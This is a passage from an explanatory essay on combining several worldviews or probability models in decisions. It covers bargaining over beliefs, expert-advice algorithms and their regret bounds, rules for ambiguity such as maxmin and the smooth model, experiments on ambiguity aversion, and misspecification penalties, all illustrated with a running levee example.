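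Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and, knowing them, don't want to revise their own. The cake example depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose Alice and Bob both started at even odds, and each then saw a separate piece of evidence, equally strong but pointing in opposite directions. Once they learn each other's beliefs, they should both return to 0.5. The bet is then worth only 15 to each, and they should share the cake. If Bob has information that Alice lacks, Critch suggests that she could give up some of her weight in exchange for it. A full procedure would also have to deal with parties who misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal.

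The parties must also keep to the agreement after one of them has lost. When the cake turns out to be green, Alice gets nothing and would like to renegotiate. If the loser could always insist on an equal split, each party would again get 20. Critch and Russell therefore argue for such contracts only for parties willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

Desai and colleagues built a simple machine of this kind and examined how the losing party would judge it. The machine moves across a grid with two goals. The first party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is slippery, so one move in five fails. In a world where moves always succeed, the machine first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the odds in the first party's favour by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes the odds had risen about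 sixfold, and the machine turned towards goal 1.

In a slippery world, the first move went wrong. The first party had assigned this zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. The same would happen to any party that ruled out an event that then occurred. If the first party had allowed a one-in-a-hundred chance of a slip, the odds against it would have risen by a factor of only 20.

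The researchers then simulated the reward the losing party would expect at each step, given its own beliefs. The second party's expectation stayed up until the machine turned away from goal 2, then fell sharply. The first party's expectation collapsed as soon as that party's weight reached zero. Desai and colleagues recognise that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The experiment covers only two runs in one small environment, but it shows that the commitment problem can arise suddenly, after a period when both parties were content.

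### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but only because they disagree about the cake. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, and argued that it gives an outside observer no reason to adopt the shared preference. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a poor country considering a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The rest value the old way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do.

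Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give a starker case, in which two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not duelling at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that it should forbid it.

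They propose that society should have to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that society's utility function is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. With equal weights, society would assign a probability of 0.5 to the cake being red and value the bet at 15 for each person, so it would share the cake. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet produces 30 units of utility in total and sharing produces 40.

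Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a less restrictive test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. A trade passes if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is at least one belief they could all share and still prefer it. The cake bet fails because Alice would need the probability of red to be above 2/3 and Bob would need it to be below 1/3. But some trades pass even though the parties disagree. In one example, an inventor thinks her company has a 90% chance of making $10 million but is unwilling to risk $1 million of her own. An investor who puts the chance at 30% provides the money in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on 90%, so its purpose is to share risk. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that even this test may exclude too many trades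 when people can't settle on a single probability.

Averaging beliefs can also go wrong because it ignores the evidence behind them. Mongin gives the example of an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose 5% of the balls are white and both people draw one. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives a probability of only 0.05 that the number of white balls drawn is even. An observer who averages their probabilities also gets 0.05. But an observer who asks why both gave such a low number can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition, which can require society to follow a preference that everyone would drop after pooling their private information.

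Mongin also describes an impossibility theorem. Suppose an observer wants to be an expected utility maximiser of the same kind as the individuals and to respect all their unanimous preferences. If the individuals differ enough in both beliefs and values, the observer must copy one person's beliefs or one person's values. Under a stricter version of the unanimity condition, the observer cannot succeed. Critch and Russell's machine avoids this result because its utility for an outcome depends on the hidden coin as well as on the outcome, whereas the theorem assumes that a given outcome always has the same utility.

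The objection has limited force for Alice and Bob themselves if they have already shared their evidence and still disagree, because each expects to gain. But an agent that holds both worldviews knows that Alice and Bob cannot both be right to expect 27. Whether it should bet depends on why it gives weight to both worldviews. It may be unsure whose values are correct, and think that the worldview with the more accurate facts is likely to have the better values. A red cake is then a reason to serve Alice's values, and the bet is worth 27 by the agent's own standards. If the agent simply cares about both sets of values, the cake's colour doesn't affect how much each set matters, and the agent should share. The hidden coin is useful in the proof, but an agent needs a separate reason to believe that facts and values are linked in this way.

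### Learning from expert advice

Critch and Russell's rule rewards a party for its predictions, whereas Ngo's policy approach would reward a worldview for the quality of its advice. The theory of learning from expert advice covers both cases. An agent consults N advisers over T rounds, and after each round every adviser receives a loss between 0 and 1. The agent's regret is its own total loss minus that of the best adviser in hindsight. The agent tries to keep its regret low for every possible sequence of losses, so the theory doesn't assume that any adviser has a true model of the world.

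The standard method is exponential weights, which *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) sets out as follows:

weight of adviser i ∝ starting weight × exp(−η × total loss so far)

The learning rate η controls how quickly the agent responds to losses. The agent can follow one adviser picked at random, with probability equal to its weight, or average the advisers' recommendations where that makes sense.

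Bayes' rule is a special case of exponential weights. Suppose the advisers are models that forecast probabilities, and a model's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. With η = 1, exp(−total loss) is the product of the probabilities the model gave to everything observed so far, which is the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the model's prior weight. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes exponential weights as a generalisation of the Bayesian mixture to other losses. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) shows that under this logarithmic loss, which can exceed 1, the mixture's total loss is at most ln N above that of its best model, however many observations there are, if the N models start with equal weights. For ten models, that limit is about 2.3.

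For losses between 0 and 1 in general, regret can grow with time. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates, is

regret ≤ (ln N) / η + ηT / 8

The first term is large if the agent learns too slowly, and the second is large if it overreacts to each round. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes their sum, which gives a bound of √((T/2) ln N). For ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.14 and the bound is about 33.9, or 0.034 per round.

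In the town's century with 54 low years, this method reaches a very different result from Bayes' rule. Suppose the council has three advisers, who always recommend raising the levee, moving the quarter and doing half of each. If an act's loss is 1 minus a tenth of its payoff, their total losses are 46, 54 and 40. The best learning rate for three advisers and a hundred rounds is about 0.30, and the council ends with these weights:

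| Adviser | Total loss | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the levee | 46 | 0.14 |
| Move the low quarter | 54 | 0.01 |
| Do half of each | 40 | 0.84 |

Bayes' rule led to the levee, but exponential weights favour the compromise because it is listed as a separate adviser. The guarantee covers only listed advisers, so plausible compromises are worth listing separately.

### When the agent can score only the act it took

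The council can work out what each act would have earned, because it sees whether the river was low and knows the payoffs. But often an agent learns only the result of what it did. A student who applies to MIT never finds out what would have happened if she hadn't. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where a gambler sees only the result of the lever he pulled.

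*Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard solution, EXP4, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire proposed in 2002. In each round, the agent picks an adviser at random according to the weights and takes an act that the adviser recommends. It then divides the loss by its overall probability of taking that act and assigns the result to every adviser that recommended the act. The other advisers get a loss of zero for that round. If an adviser gives probabilities for several acts, the agent multiplies the result by the probability that adviser gave to the act taken.

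The division corrects for how rarely the agent tries an act. Suppose an act has a loss of 1 and the agent takes it with probability 0.2. When the agent takes the act, it assigns the advisers who recommended it an estimated loss of 1/0.2 = 5. In the other 80% of cases, it takes a different act and assigns them an estimated loss of 0. The estimates average 0.2 × 5 = 1, the true loss, but any single estimate can be far from it. The agent therefore needs more rounds to tell good advisers from bad ones.

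For K acts, the usual guarantee for EXP4 is √(2KT ln N). *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) gives the same constant for advisers whose recommendations stay fixed, with K as the worst case. The bounds for ten advisers, 1,000 rounds and three acts are:

| What the agent can score | Bound | Regret over 1,000 rounds | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every adviser, in every round | √((T/2) ln N) | 33.9 | 0.034 |
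| Only advice that matches the act taken | √(2KT ln N) | 117.5 | 0.118 |

The guarantee for scoring advice is about 3.5 times weaker than the one for scoring forecasts, which gives an idea of how much harder advice is to score. The agent would need 12,000 rounds to bring the bound for advice down to 0.034 per round. This is a serious drawback of Ngo's approach, since few people make even a thousand comparable decisions with the help of the same worldviews.

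Better algorithms can reduce this regret only slightly. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) prove in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that when there are at least as many advisers as acts, the best achievable regret grows in proportion to √(KT ln(N/K)). In their proof, an opponent divides most of the advisers into groups, and the advisers in each group choose between that group's own pair of acts. One adviser in one group may be slightly better than chance. Trying one group's acts reveals nothing useful about the other groups, so the agent has to investigate them one at a time. The result establishes how regret must grow with the number of acts but leaves the constant open, so the factor of 3.5 compares two guarantees rather than two unavoidable losses.

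The bound on regret is much lower when the advisers nearly agree. *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* replaces K with a measure of disagreement, which is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities the advisers give each act, summed over all acts. If no gap is larger than 0.1, the total for three acts is at most 0.3, and the bound falls from 117.5 to 37.2. An agent therefore loses little by not knowing which worldview is best when conflicting worldviews recommend nearly the same acts.

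## Decision rules when several probability models are possible

Rules that reweight advisers need a record of results, which a council that has just commissioned models A and B doesn't have. The council may also see no good reason to start with one weight on A rather than another. Even if it were certain of model A, it would face a one-in-ten chance of a high river. Economists call this risk, and they call uncertainty about whether to use A's 0.9 or B's 0.1 ambiguity. The Bayesian average merges the two into one predictive probability, so an agent that uses it can't be more cautious about ambiguity than about risk. Other rules allow this extra caution, but they usually assume that one of the listed models is right. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) treats the fear that all of them are wrong as a further kind of uncertainty.

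### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people treat known and unknown probabilities differently and have no wish to stop. In one of his examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. In the version on the teaching site EconPort, a winning bet pays $100. There are four bets to consider:

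| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People typically choose "red" over "black", and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". No single credence b in black fits both choices. Choosing "red" over "black" requires b < 1/3. The credence in yellow is 2/3 − b, so choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" requires 2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which simplifies to b > 1/3. A different utility for money wouldn't help, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

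The choices violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under this principle, if two acts have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Both bets in the first pair pay nothing on yellow, and both in the second pair pay $100. Without the yellow column, the two pairs are identical, so anyone who picks "red" should also pick "red or yellow". People instead pick the bet with the known chance in both pairs. Ellsberg called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and thought that a definite decision rule could describe it.

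### Judging an act by its worst model

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 that someone with no prior probabilities should choose the act with the best worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived a rule of this kind from assumptions about choice. The agent has a set C of probability models and values each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it:

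value(act) = min over P in C of EU(act under P)

In the urn example, C can contain every possible mixture of black and yellow balls. With utility measured in dollars, "red" is worth $33.33 and "black" is worth nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth $66.67 and "red or yellow" is worth $33.33. The rule therefore produces the usual choices. In the river example, raising the levee and moving the low quarter are each worth 1 under their worse model. Doing half of each is worth 6 under both models, so the council does that.

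To get this result, Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom. Under the full axiom, an agent that prefers act f to act g must also prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h, for any act h. They require this only when h gives the same result in every state of the world, a condition they call certainty-independence. They also assume uncertainty aversion, meaning that an agent indifferent between two acts never ranks a mixture of them lower than either. Together with standard assumptions, such as a complete and transitive ranking, these conditions hold exactly when the agent maximises the minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of probabilities.

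Full independence rules out hedging. Under the maxmin rule, the levee and the move are each worth 1. A coin toss between them is worth 5 whether the river is low or high, so it is worth 5 under both models. An agent that obeys full independence and is indifferent between the two projects cannot prefer the coin toss to either.

Howard Raiffa's well-known reply to Ellsberg was that someone who must bet on a colour from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion can toss a fair coin to choose the colour. The chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever the urn contains, so there seems to be no reason to pay more for an urn known to contain equal numbers. The reply works only if the agent evaluates the whole plan before tossing. Once the coin has landed on "red", the agent holds an ordinary bet on red, with a worst case of zero, and may prefer a different bet. Likewise, a council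 that tossed a coin and got the levee would be left with an act worth 1 by its own rule.

The maxmin rule also ignores how plausible each model is. Suppose doing half of each were worth only 1.5 under both models. Maxmin would choose this option over the levee, whose worst case is 1, even if the council were 99% confident in model A and the levee were worth 8.92 on average. The rule therefore gives sensible results only if the agent chooses sensibly which models to include.

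### Mixing the worst case with the best, and minimising regret

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which puts a weight α on an act's worst case and the rest on its best case:

value(act) = α × worst expected utility + (1 − α) × best expected utility

Raising the levee scores 1α + 9(1 − α) = 9 − 8α, against 6 for doing half of each, so the levee does better when α is below 0.375. Moving the low quarter scores the same as the levee, so the council would need something else to break the tie. This rule satisfies certainty-independence but can violate uncertainty aversion. At α = 0.3, the levee and the move each score 6.6 and a coin toss between them scores 5, so the council would prefer either project to hedging.

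The same α applies to Ellsberg's urn, where the usual choices require it to be above 0.5. A council whose α is low enough to favor raising the levee under Hurwicz's rule would therefore bet on black rather than red. This makes it awkward for people who prefer known chances to justify raising the levee by that rule.

Savage suggested minimising regret, the gap between what an act achieves and the best that any available act could have achieved. If model A is right, the levee is worth 9 and half of each is worth 6, a regret of 3. Half of each has the same regret under B. The levee has no regret under A but a regret of 8 under B, and the reverse holds for the move. The council picks the act with the smallest maximum regret:

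minimise, over acts, the largest value of (best expected utility under P − EU(act under P))

This again leads to half of each, with a maximum regret of 3. But the ranking of two acts can now depend on which other acts are available. Suppose a developer proposes building houses on the flood plain, which would pay 20 in a low year and −10 in a high one, and so be worth 17 under A and −7 under B. The maximum regret is now 11 for half of each (under A), 8 for the levee (under both models), and 16 for the move and for the houses. Adding the houses makes the council switch from half of each to the levee, even though it rejects the houses. Nash's bargaining solution excludes this kind of reversal by assumption. Minimax regret also fails to explain Ellsberg's urn, because the two bets in each pair have equal maximum regret.

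### The smooth model

Each of these rules looks only at extreme cases and makes no use of the weight p. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights but pass each model's expected utility through an increasing function φ before averaging. For the river, this gives:

value(act) = p × φ(EU under A) + (1 − p) × φ(EU under B)

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as its input grows, as a square root does, a loss under one model counts for more than an equal gain under the other. The agent therefore dislikes acts whose value depends on which model is right. With a square root and p = 0.7, the levee scores 0.7 × √9 + 0.3 × √1 = 2.40, and half of each scores √6 = 2.45. The council therefore does half of each, even though the levee has the higher plain average (6.6 versus 6).

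| Rule | Levee | Move | Half of each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, p = 0.7 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 6 | Levee |
| Maxmin | 1 | 1 | 6 | Half of each |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6 | Levee or move |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 8 | 8 | 3 | Half of each |
| Smooth model, square root, p = 0.7 | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.45 | Half of each |

Under expected utility, the council does half of each when p lies between 0.375 and 0.625. With the square root as φ, that range widens to roughly 0.275 to 0.725. A more concave φ widens it further, and in the limit the rule approaches maxmin.

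The smooth model has the advantage of separating belief from attitude. Two councils can both put 0.7 on A yet choose differently because one has a straight φ and the other a curved one. With the maxmin rule, it can be hard to tell whether a wide set C reflects poor evidence or great caution.

The rule relaxes the usual requirement that an agent multiply out its uncertainty over models and over rivers into one probability. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the rule for agents who believe that enough data would reveal the true model, as a long record of the river would reveal whether A or B is true. The paper's main axiom jointly weakens the sure-thing principle and independence. With a square root, even certainty-independence fails. If every payoff rises by 100, the levee scores 10.32 and half of each scores 10.30, so the council becomes bolder because it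 is better off in every case. Some people may find that reasonable, but it makes the zero point of the utility scale matter, unlike in expected utility.

At p = 0.7, the cautious council gives up 0.6 of a unit on average to avoid the risk of building a levee worth only 1. This is a poor trade if p is a well-founded probability and the payoffs already include everything the town cares about. Caution is easier to justify when the council has little idea what p should be, but then it also has little basis for choosing the weights in the smooth rule.

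### Sets of credences and permissible choices

Some philosophers would let the agent have a set of credences without adding a rule that always selects one act. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, motivates the idea with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems arbitrary to have a credence of exactly 54% that the next object will be toothpaste. Philosophers such as Isaac Levi and James Joyce think the right response to such thin evidence is a set of credence functions, which might give toothpaste anything from 10% to 80%. On their view, more computing power would not narrow the range, because the imprecision comes from the evidence.

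Levi permits an act only if at least one credence function in the set ranks it highest. If the council's set contains only A and B, this condition allows it to raise the levee or move the quarter, but not to do half of each, which is second best under both. If the set also contains every probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the condition allows half of each too, because that is best when the chance of a low river is between 0.4 and 0.6. Levi adds conditions that depend on the agent's value judgements.

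Another rule, maximality, excludes an act only when some single alternative is better under every credence function in the set. It permits half of each even if the set contains just A and B, because the levee is better than half of each only under A, and the move only under B. Maxmin requires half of each, which Levi's condition forbids for this two-model set, so it matters much whether a council with two models also includes every mixture of them in its set.

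### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks no rule of this kind can be right. In his argument, adapted here to the river, the council receives offers of two bets in quick succession. The high-river bet wins $15 if the river runs high and loses $10 if it stays low. The low-river bet reverses these payoffs. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. The council knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money here, and learns nothing between them.

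An agent with one sharp credence always accepts at least one of the two bets, because the high-river bet has a positive expected value when the chance of a low river is below 0.6, and the low-river bet does when that chance is above 0.4. If the chance ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$7.50 to $12.50. A council that considers each bet separately under a permissive rule may then refuse both and forgo the certain $5 it would get by accepting both. Elga considers this plainly irrational, while Levi accepted that his theory permits it.

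One of several repairs Elga considers is that the agent could always use the middle of its range, so someone with a range of 10% to 80% would bet as if at 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste is worth exactly $45 to them, and it seems as arbitrary for thin evidence to fix an exact price as to fix an exact credence. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) adds the philosopher Sarah Moss's point that someone who follows the midpoint rule need not bet like any agent with a sharp credence.

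Alternatively, refusing one bet could narrow the agent's credences so that it accepts the other. Its beliefs would then depend on actions that provide no evidence. Someone with an imprecise credence in rain might reasonably wear either a poncho or a suede jacket, but putting on the poncho is no reason to become more confident of rain.

The agent could also keep its beliefs unchanged and plan to accept the low-river bet if it refuses the high-river bet. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she is offered the low-river bet, her possible gains and losses are the same whether or not she has already refused another bet. If she may refuse the low-river bet when it is the only one offered, he argues, she may also refuse it after refusing the high-river bet, since she attaches no value to keeping plans. For the same reason, he rejects rules that assess whole sequences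 of acts.

These arguments don't defeat maxmin with foresight, as Elga concedes in the errata. If the council accepts the high-river bet, it will also accept the low-river bet, because accepting guarantees $5 while refusing leaves a worst expected value of −$7.50. If it refuses the high-river bet, it will also refuse the low-river bet, whose worst expected value alone is −$7.50. Looking ahead, the council compares a guaranteed $5 with nothing, so it accepts both bets.

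Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can choose sensibly over time. Moss proposes that such an agent acts by identifying with one credence function in its set, much as someone in a moral dilemma might commit to one of their conflicting values. If the council keeps the same function for both offers, it accepts at least one bet. It might switch functions between the offers and refuse both, but Moss compares this to an ordinary change of mind, which people don't always consider irrational.

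Elga is right that an agent that decides on each offer in isolation can needlessly give up money. But the council knows about both offers from the start, so it can protect itself by deciding on them jointly. It can protect itself the same way against the sure losses that Rabinowicz discusses. Elga's conclusion is also about perfect rationality. He notes that his argument doesn't apply to the maxmin theory if the theory is read as advice for less than ideal agents, which include agents that can't merge their models.

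### Reversed plans and unwelcome information

A maxmin agent with foresight will also sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, a problem Elga credits to the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose that, with Ellsberg's urn, the agent has chosen "black or yellow", which has a known two-thirds chance of winning. After the draw, someone will tell it whether the ball is yellow, and it may then switch to "red or yellow".

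If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent has to choose between red and black. The chance of red is now between 1/3, if all 60 unknown balls are black, and 1, if they are all yellow. The chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The maxmin rule favors red, so the agent switches and carries out the plan "red or yellow", which it ranked lower at the start.

An agent that foresees the switch knows that hearing about the ball will leave it with a bet it values at $33.33 instead of one it values at $66.67. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $33.33 not to hear. A Bayesian never has such a reason to avoid free information, because on average it does at least as well by using the information as by ignoring it.

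The smooth model can produce the same reversal. Suppose an agent with a square-root φ thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Counting a win as 1, it scores "black or yellow" at 0.82 and "red or yellow" at 0.79. On learning that the ball drawn isn't yellow, it raises its weight on all black from 1/2 to 3/4, because that result is three times as likely if the 60 balls are all black. It then scores red at 0.68 and black at 0.61, so it switches to the bet on "red or yellow".

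One response is to choose a plan at the start and keep to it, which makes the information harmless. In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the set of models for maxmin agents that can't commit to a plan. The set must be rectangular, meaning that it contains every model made by combining the set's probabilities for what the agent may learn with its probabilities for what follows. If the agent updates each model in such a set by Bayes' rule, its later choices agree with its earlier plans, as long as information arrives in a fixed order.

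In the urn example, this consistency requires the agent to include a model it knows is false. The original set includes one model in which the ball is certain not to be yellow, because all 60 unknown balls are black. It includes another in which the ball is certain to be red if it isn't yellow, because all 60 are yellow. A rectangular set must also contain the combination, in which the ball is certain to be red, even though only 30 of the 90 balls are. Including this model lowers the worst case for "black or yellow" to zero and leaves the worst case for "red or yellow" at one third. The agent now chooses "red or yellow" from the beginning and doesn't change its mind, but the theory no longer predicts the choice of "black or yellow", which it was supposed to explain.

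A rectangular set for the river would allow each year's chance of a low river to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever happened in earlier years. This suits a council that thinks the river's behaviour could change completely each winter, but if the council thinks one model holds throughout, using this set would prevent it from learning from the record.

Like a council that pools its models geometrically, a maxmin council may fail to learn even without the restriction. If it keeps both models in its set and updates each separately, their forecasts stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and it will do half of each option forever. It can avoid this by discarding models that have predicted very badly, or by using a range of weights on the models instead of the models alone. Suppose the weight on A ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. At first the levee's worst value is 3.4, and the council does half of each option. After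 one low year, Bayes' rule moves the range to between 0.79 and 0.95, the levee's worst value rises to 7.35, and the council raises the levee. A council using the smooth model learns in the same way, because it has a weight to update. From p = 0.7, one low year lifts the levee's score from 2.40 to 2.91, well above 2.45.

These problems count against maxmin as a rule for long sequences of decisions, especially if the agent can't commit to a plan. They matter less for a single choice that can't be revised, such as where to put a levee.

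### How people respond to ambiguity

An urn of unknown contents can be described as a two-stage lottery, in which chance first sets the mix of colours and then draws a ball. If people dislike such lotteries even when they know all the probabilities, their caution about ambiguity may come from failing to combine the probabilities of the two stages. Halevy (2007) tested this in *Ellsberg Revisited* with four urns of ten balls each at the University of British Columbia. Participants picked a colour to bet on in each urn and named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A random offer then determined whether they sold, which gave them a reason to name their true price. In one round, 104 people could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in a later round, 38 others could win 20.

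| Contents of the urn | Mean price, $2 prize | Mean price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown mixture | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All red or all black, with equal chance | $0.95 | $7.74 |

The chance of winning is one half in each of the three urns with known probabilities. Only 23 of the 142 participants gave all three the same price, and 22 of those gave the same price to the urn whose mix of colours was unknown. Among the other 119 participants, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from the urn with five balls of each colour. So almost all the participants who multiplied out the probabilities were neutral about ambiguity, but very few of the others were.

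Halevy also sorted the participants by theory. Only one participant fitted the standard maxmin model, in which people treat known two-stage lotteries correctly and are averse only to unknown probabilities. Of the rest, 25 fitted expected utility, 58 fitted a version of the smooth model in which people apply the same caution to known lotteries, and 58 fitted a theory by Uzi Segal in which people distort probabilities at each stage. Some of this sorting required judgement, because 47 participants ranked the urns in an order that none of the theories predicts exactly.

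Later experiments found a looser connection. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido report in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* that most of their ambiguity-neutral participants failed to multiply out known probabilities. Almost a quarter of the participants who multiplied them correctly were not ambiguity-neutral, and all of them were from the more mathematically trained part of the sample. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, most participants handled known two-stage lotteries correctly when the numbers were simple. Their attitudes to ambiguity were more closely related to how they treated lotteries in which the first-stage probabilities were their own estimates. The council's weights on A and B are also its own estimates.

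A correlation can't show whether confusion about two-stage lotteries causes ambiguity aversion. Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, therefore taught half of 130 students in Hamburg how to multiply out the probabilities, while the other half learned some Dutch grammar. For each kind of bet, the researchers found the known chance of winning that a student considered just as good as betting on an event, and did the same for the opposite event. For someone neutral about the uncertainty, the two chances add up to 100%. Aversion is the amount by which they fall short:

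| Bet | Taught Dutch grammar | Taught to multiply out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage lottery, equal first-stage chances | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Two-stage lottery, unequal first-stage chances | 13.9% | 4.3% |
| Envelope with an unknown mixture of colours | 22.2% | 17.8% |
| Share price of a company in Hong Kong | 26.2% | 21.4% |

The lesson removed most of the aversion to known two-stage lotteries but had no statistically significant effect on aversion to ambiguity. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.64 among students who learned grammar (for lotteries with equal first-stage chances) and about zero among those who learned to multiply. Wu and colleagues suggest that two-stage lotteries seem ambiguous to people who can't work them out, and that these people dislike the lotteries because they dislike ambiguity, rather than the reverse. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect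 on ambiguity aversion, and the data for the envelope are compatible with a fall of up to about 12 points. But the results are good evidence that arithmetic mistakes don't fully explain ambiguity aversion.

Ambiguity aversion may be less common than Ellsberg's example suggests. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve varied the number of red balls to find the point at which each participant was indifferent between bets with known and unknown odds. Assuming that participants treated the unknown colours as equally likely predicted their choices better than maxmin or Hurwicz's rule did, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) propose that people dislike betting on something they don't know when they think the answer is knowable, and mind less when the outcome seems random. If so, councillors may be more uneasy about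 risking the town on model A, which a hydrologist could confirm or refute, than about the chance of a high year under a model they trust. Other experiments suggest that people's attitudes to a list of models that may omit the true one fall between their attitudes to a list they can rely on and to an urn about which they know almost nothing.

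## Decisions when every model may be wrong

The rules for ambiguity protect the council against trusting the wrong model on its list, but not against a river that no model on the list describes. A council with only model A has no protection, because maxmin over a single model is the same as expected utility. It raises the levee as if it knew that the chance of a low river was 0.9. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, proposes a criterion for people who regard all their models as approximations. This criterion can make them more cautious even when they have only one model.

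### A penalty that grows with distance

The criterion separates structured models from unstructured ones. Structured models are those the decision-maker has a substantive reason to consider, such as a scientific theory. For the council, these are A and B. Unstructured models are all the other ways of assigning probabilities to the same events, and nobody has to believe them. Orlando, in *When Models Are Wrong*, compares them to stress tests, because they show how badly an act could turn out if the structured models were somewhat wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already used the distinction in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020).

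If Q is the set of structured models, the value of an act is

value(act) = min over all p of [ EU(act under p) + min over q in Q of c(p, q) ]

The penalty c(p, q) is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. One can imagine an opponent who sets the river's probabilities to hurt the council as much as possible, but must compensate the council for moving them away from its nearest model.

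The most convenient penalty is based on relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q:

R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × ln( p(s) / q(s) )

The sum runs over the possible states s. If p were the truth, R(p‖q) would be the average amount by which each observation favoured p over q, on a logarithmic scale. A river that is low half the time is at a distance of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 from model A, while model B is at a distance of 1.76 from A. Multiplying the distance by a positive number λ gives the entropic form of the criterion:

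value(act) = min over all p of [ EU(act under p) + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) ]

A lower λ reduces the imaginary opponent's penalty for departing from the models, so it represents more fear that all of them are wrong. When λ is infinite, any departure carries an infinite penalty, so p has to be one of the structured models and the rule becomes maxmin. On this account, a maxmin agent dislikes not knowing which model is right but doesn't fear that all of them are wrong. When Q contains a single model, the entropic form describes what economists call multiplier preferences, which Hansen and Sargent introduced in 2001, building on work in control engineering.

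### Caution with only one model

Nobody has to search through every possible p, because the entropic form has a simple solution:

value(act) = min over q in Q of −λ × ln( E_q[ exp(−u/λ) ] )

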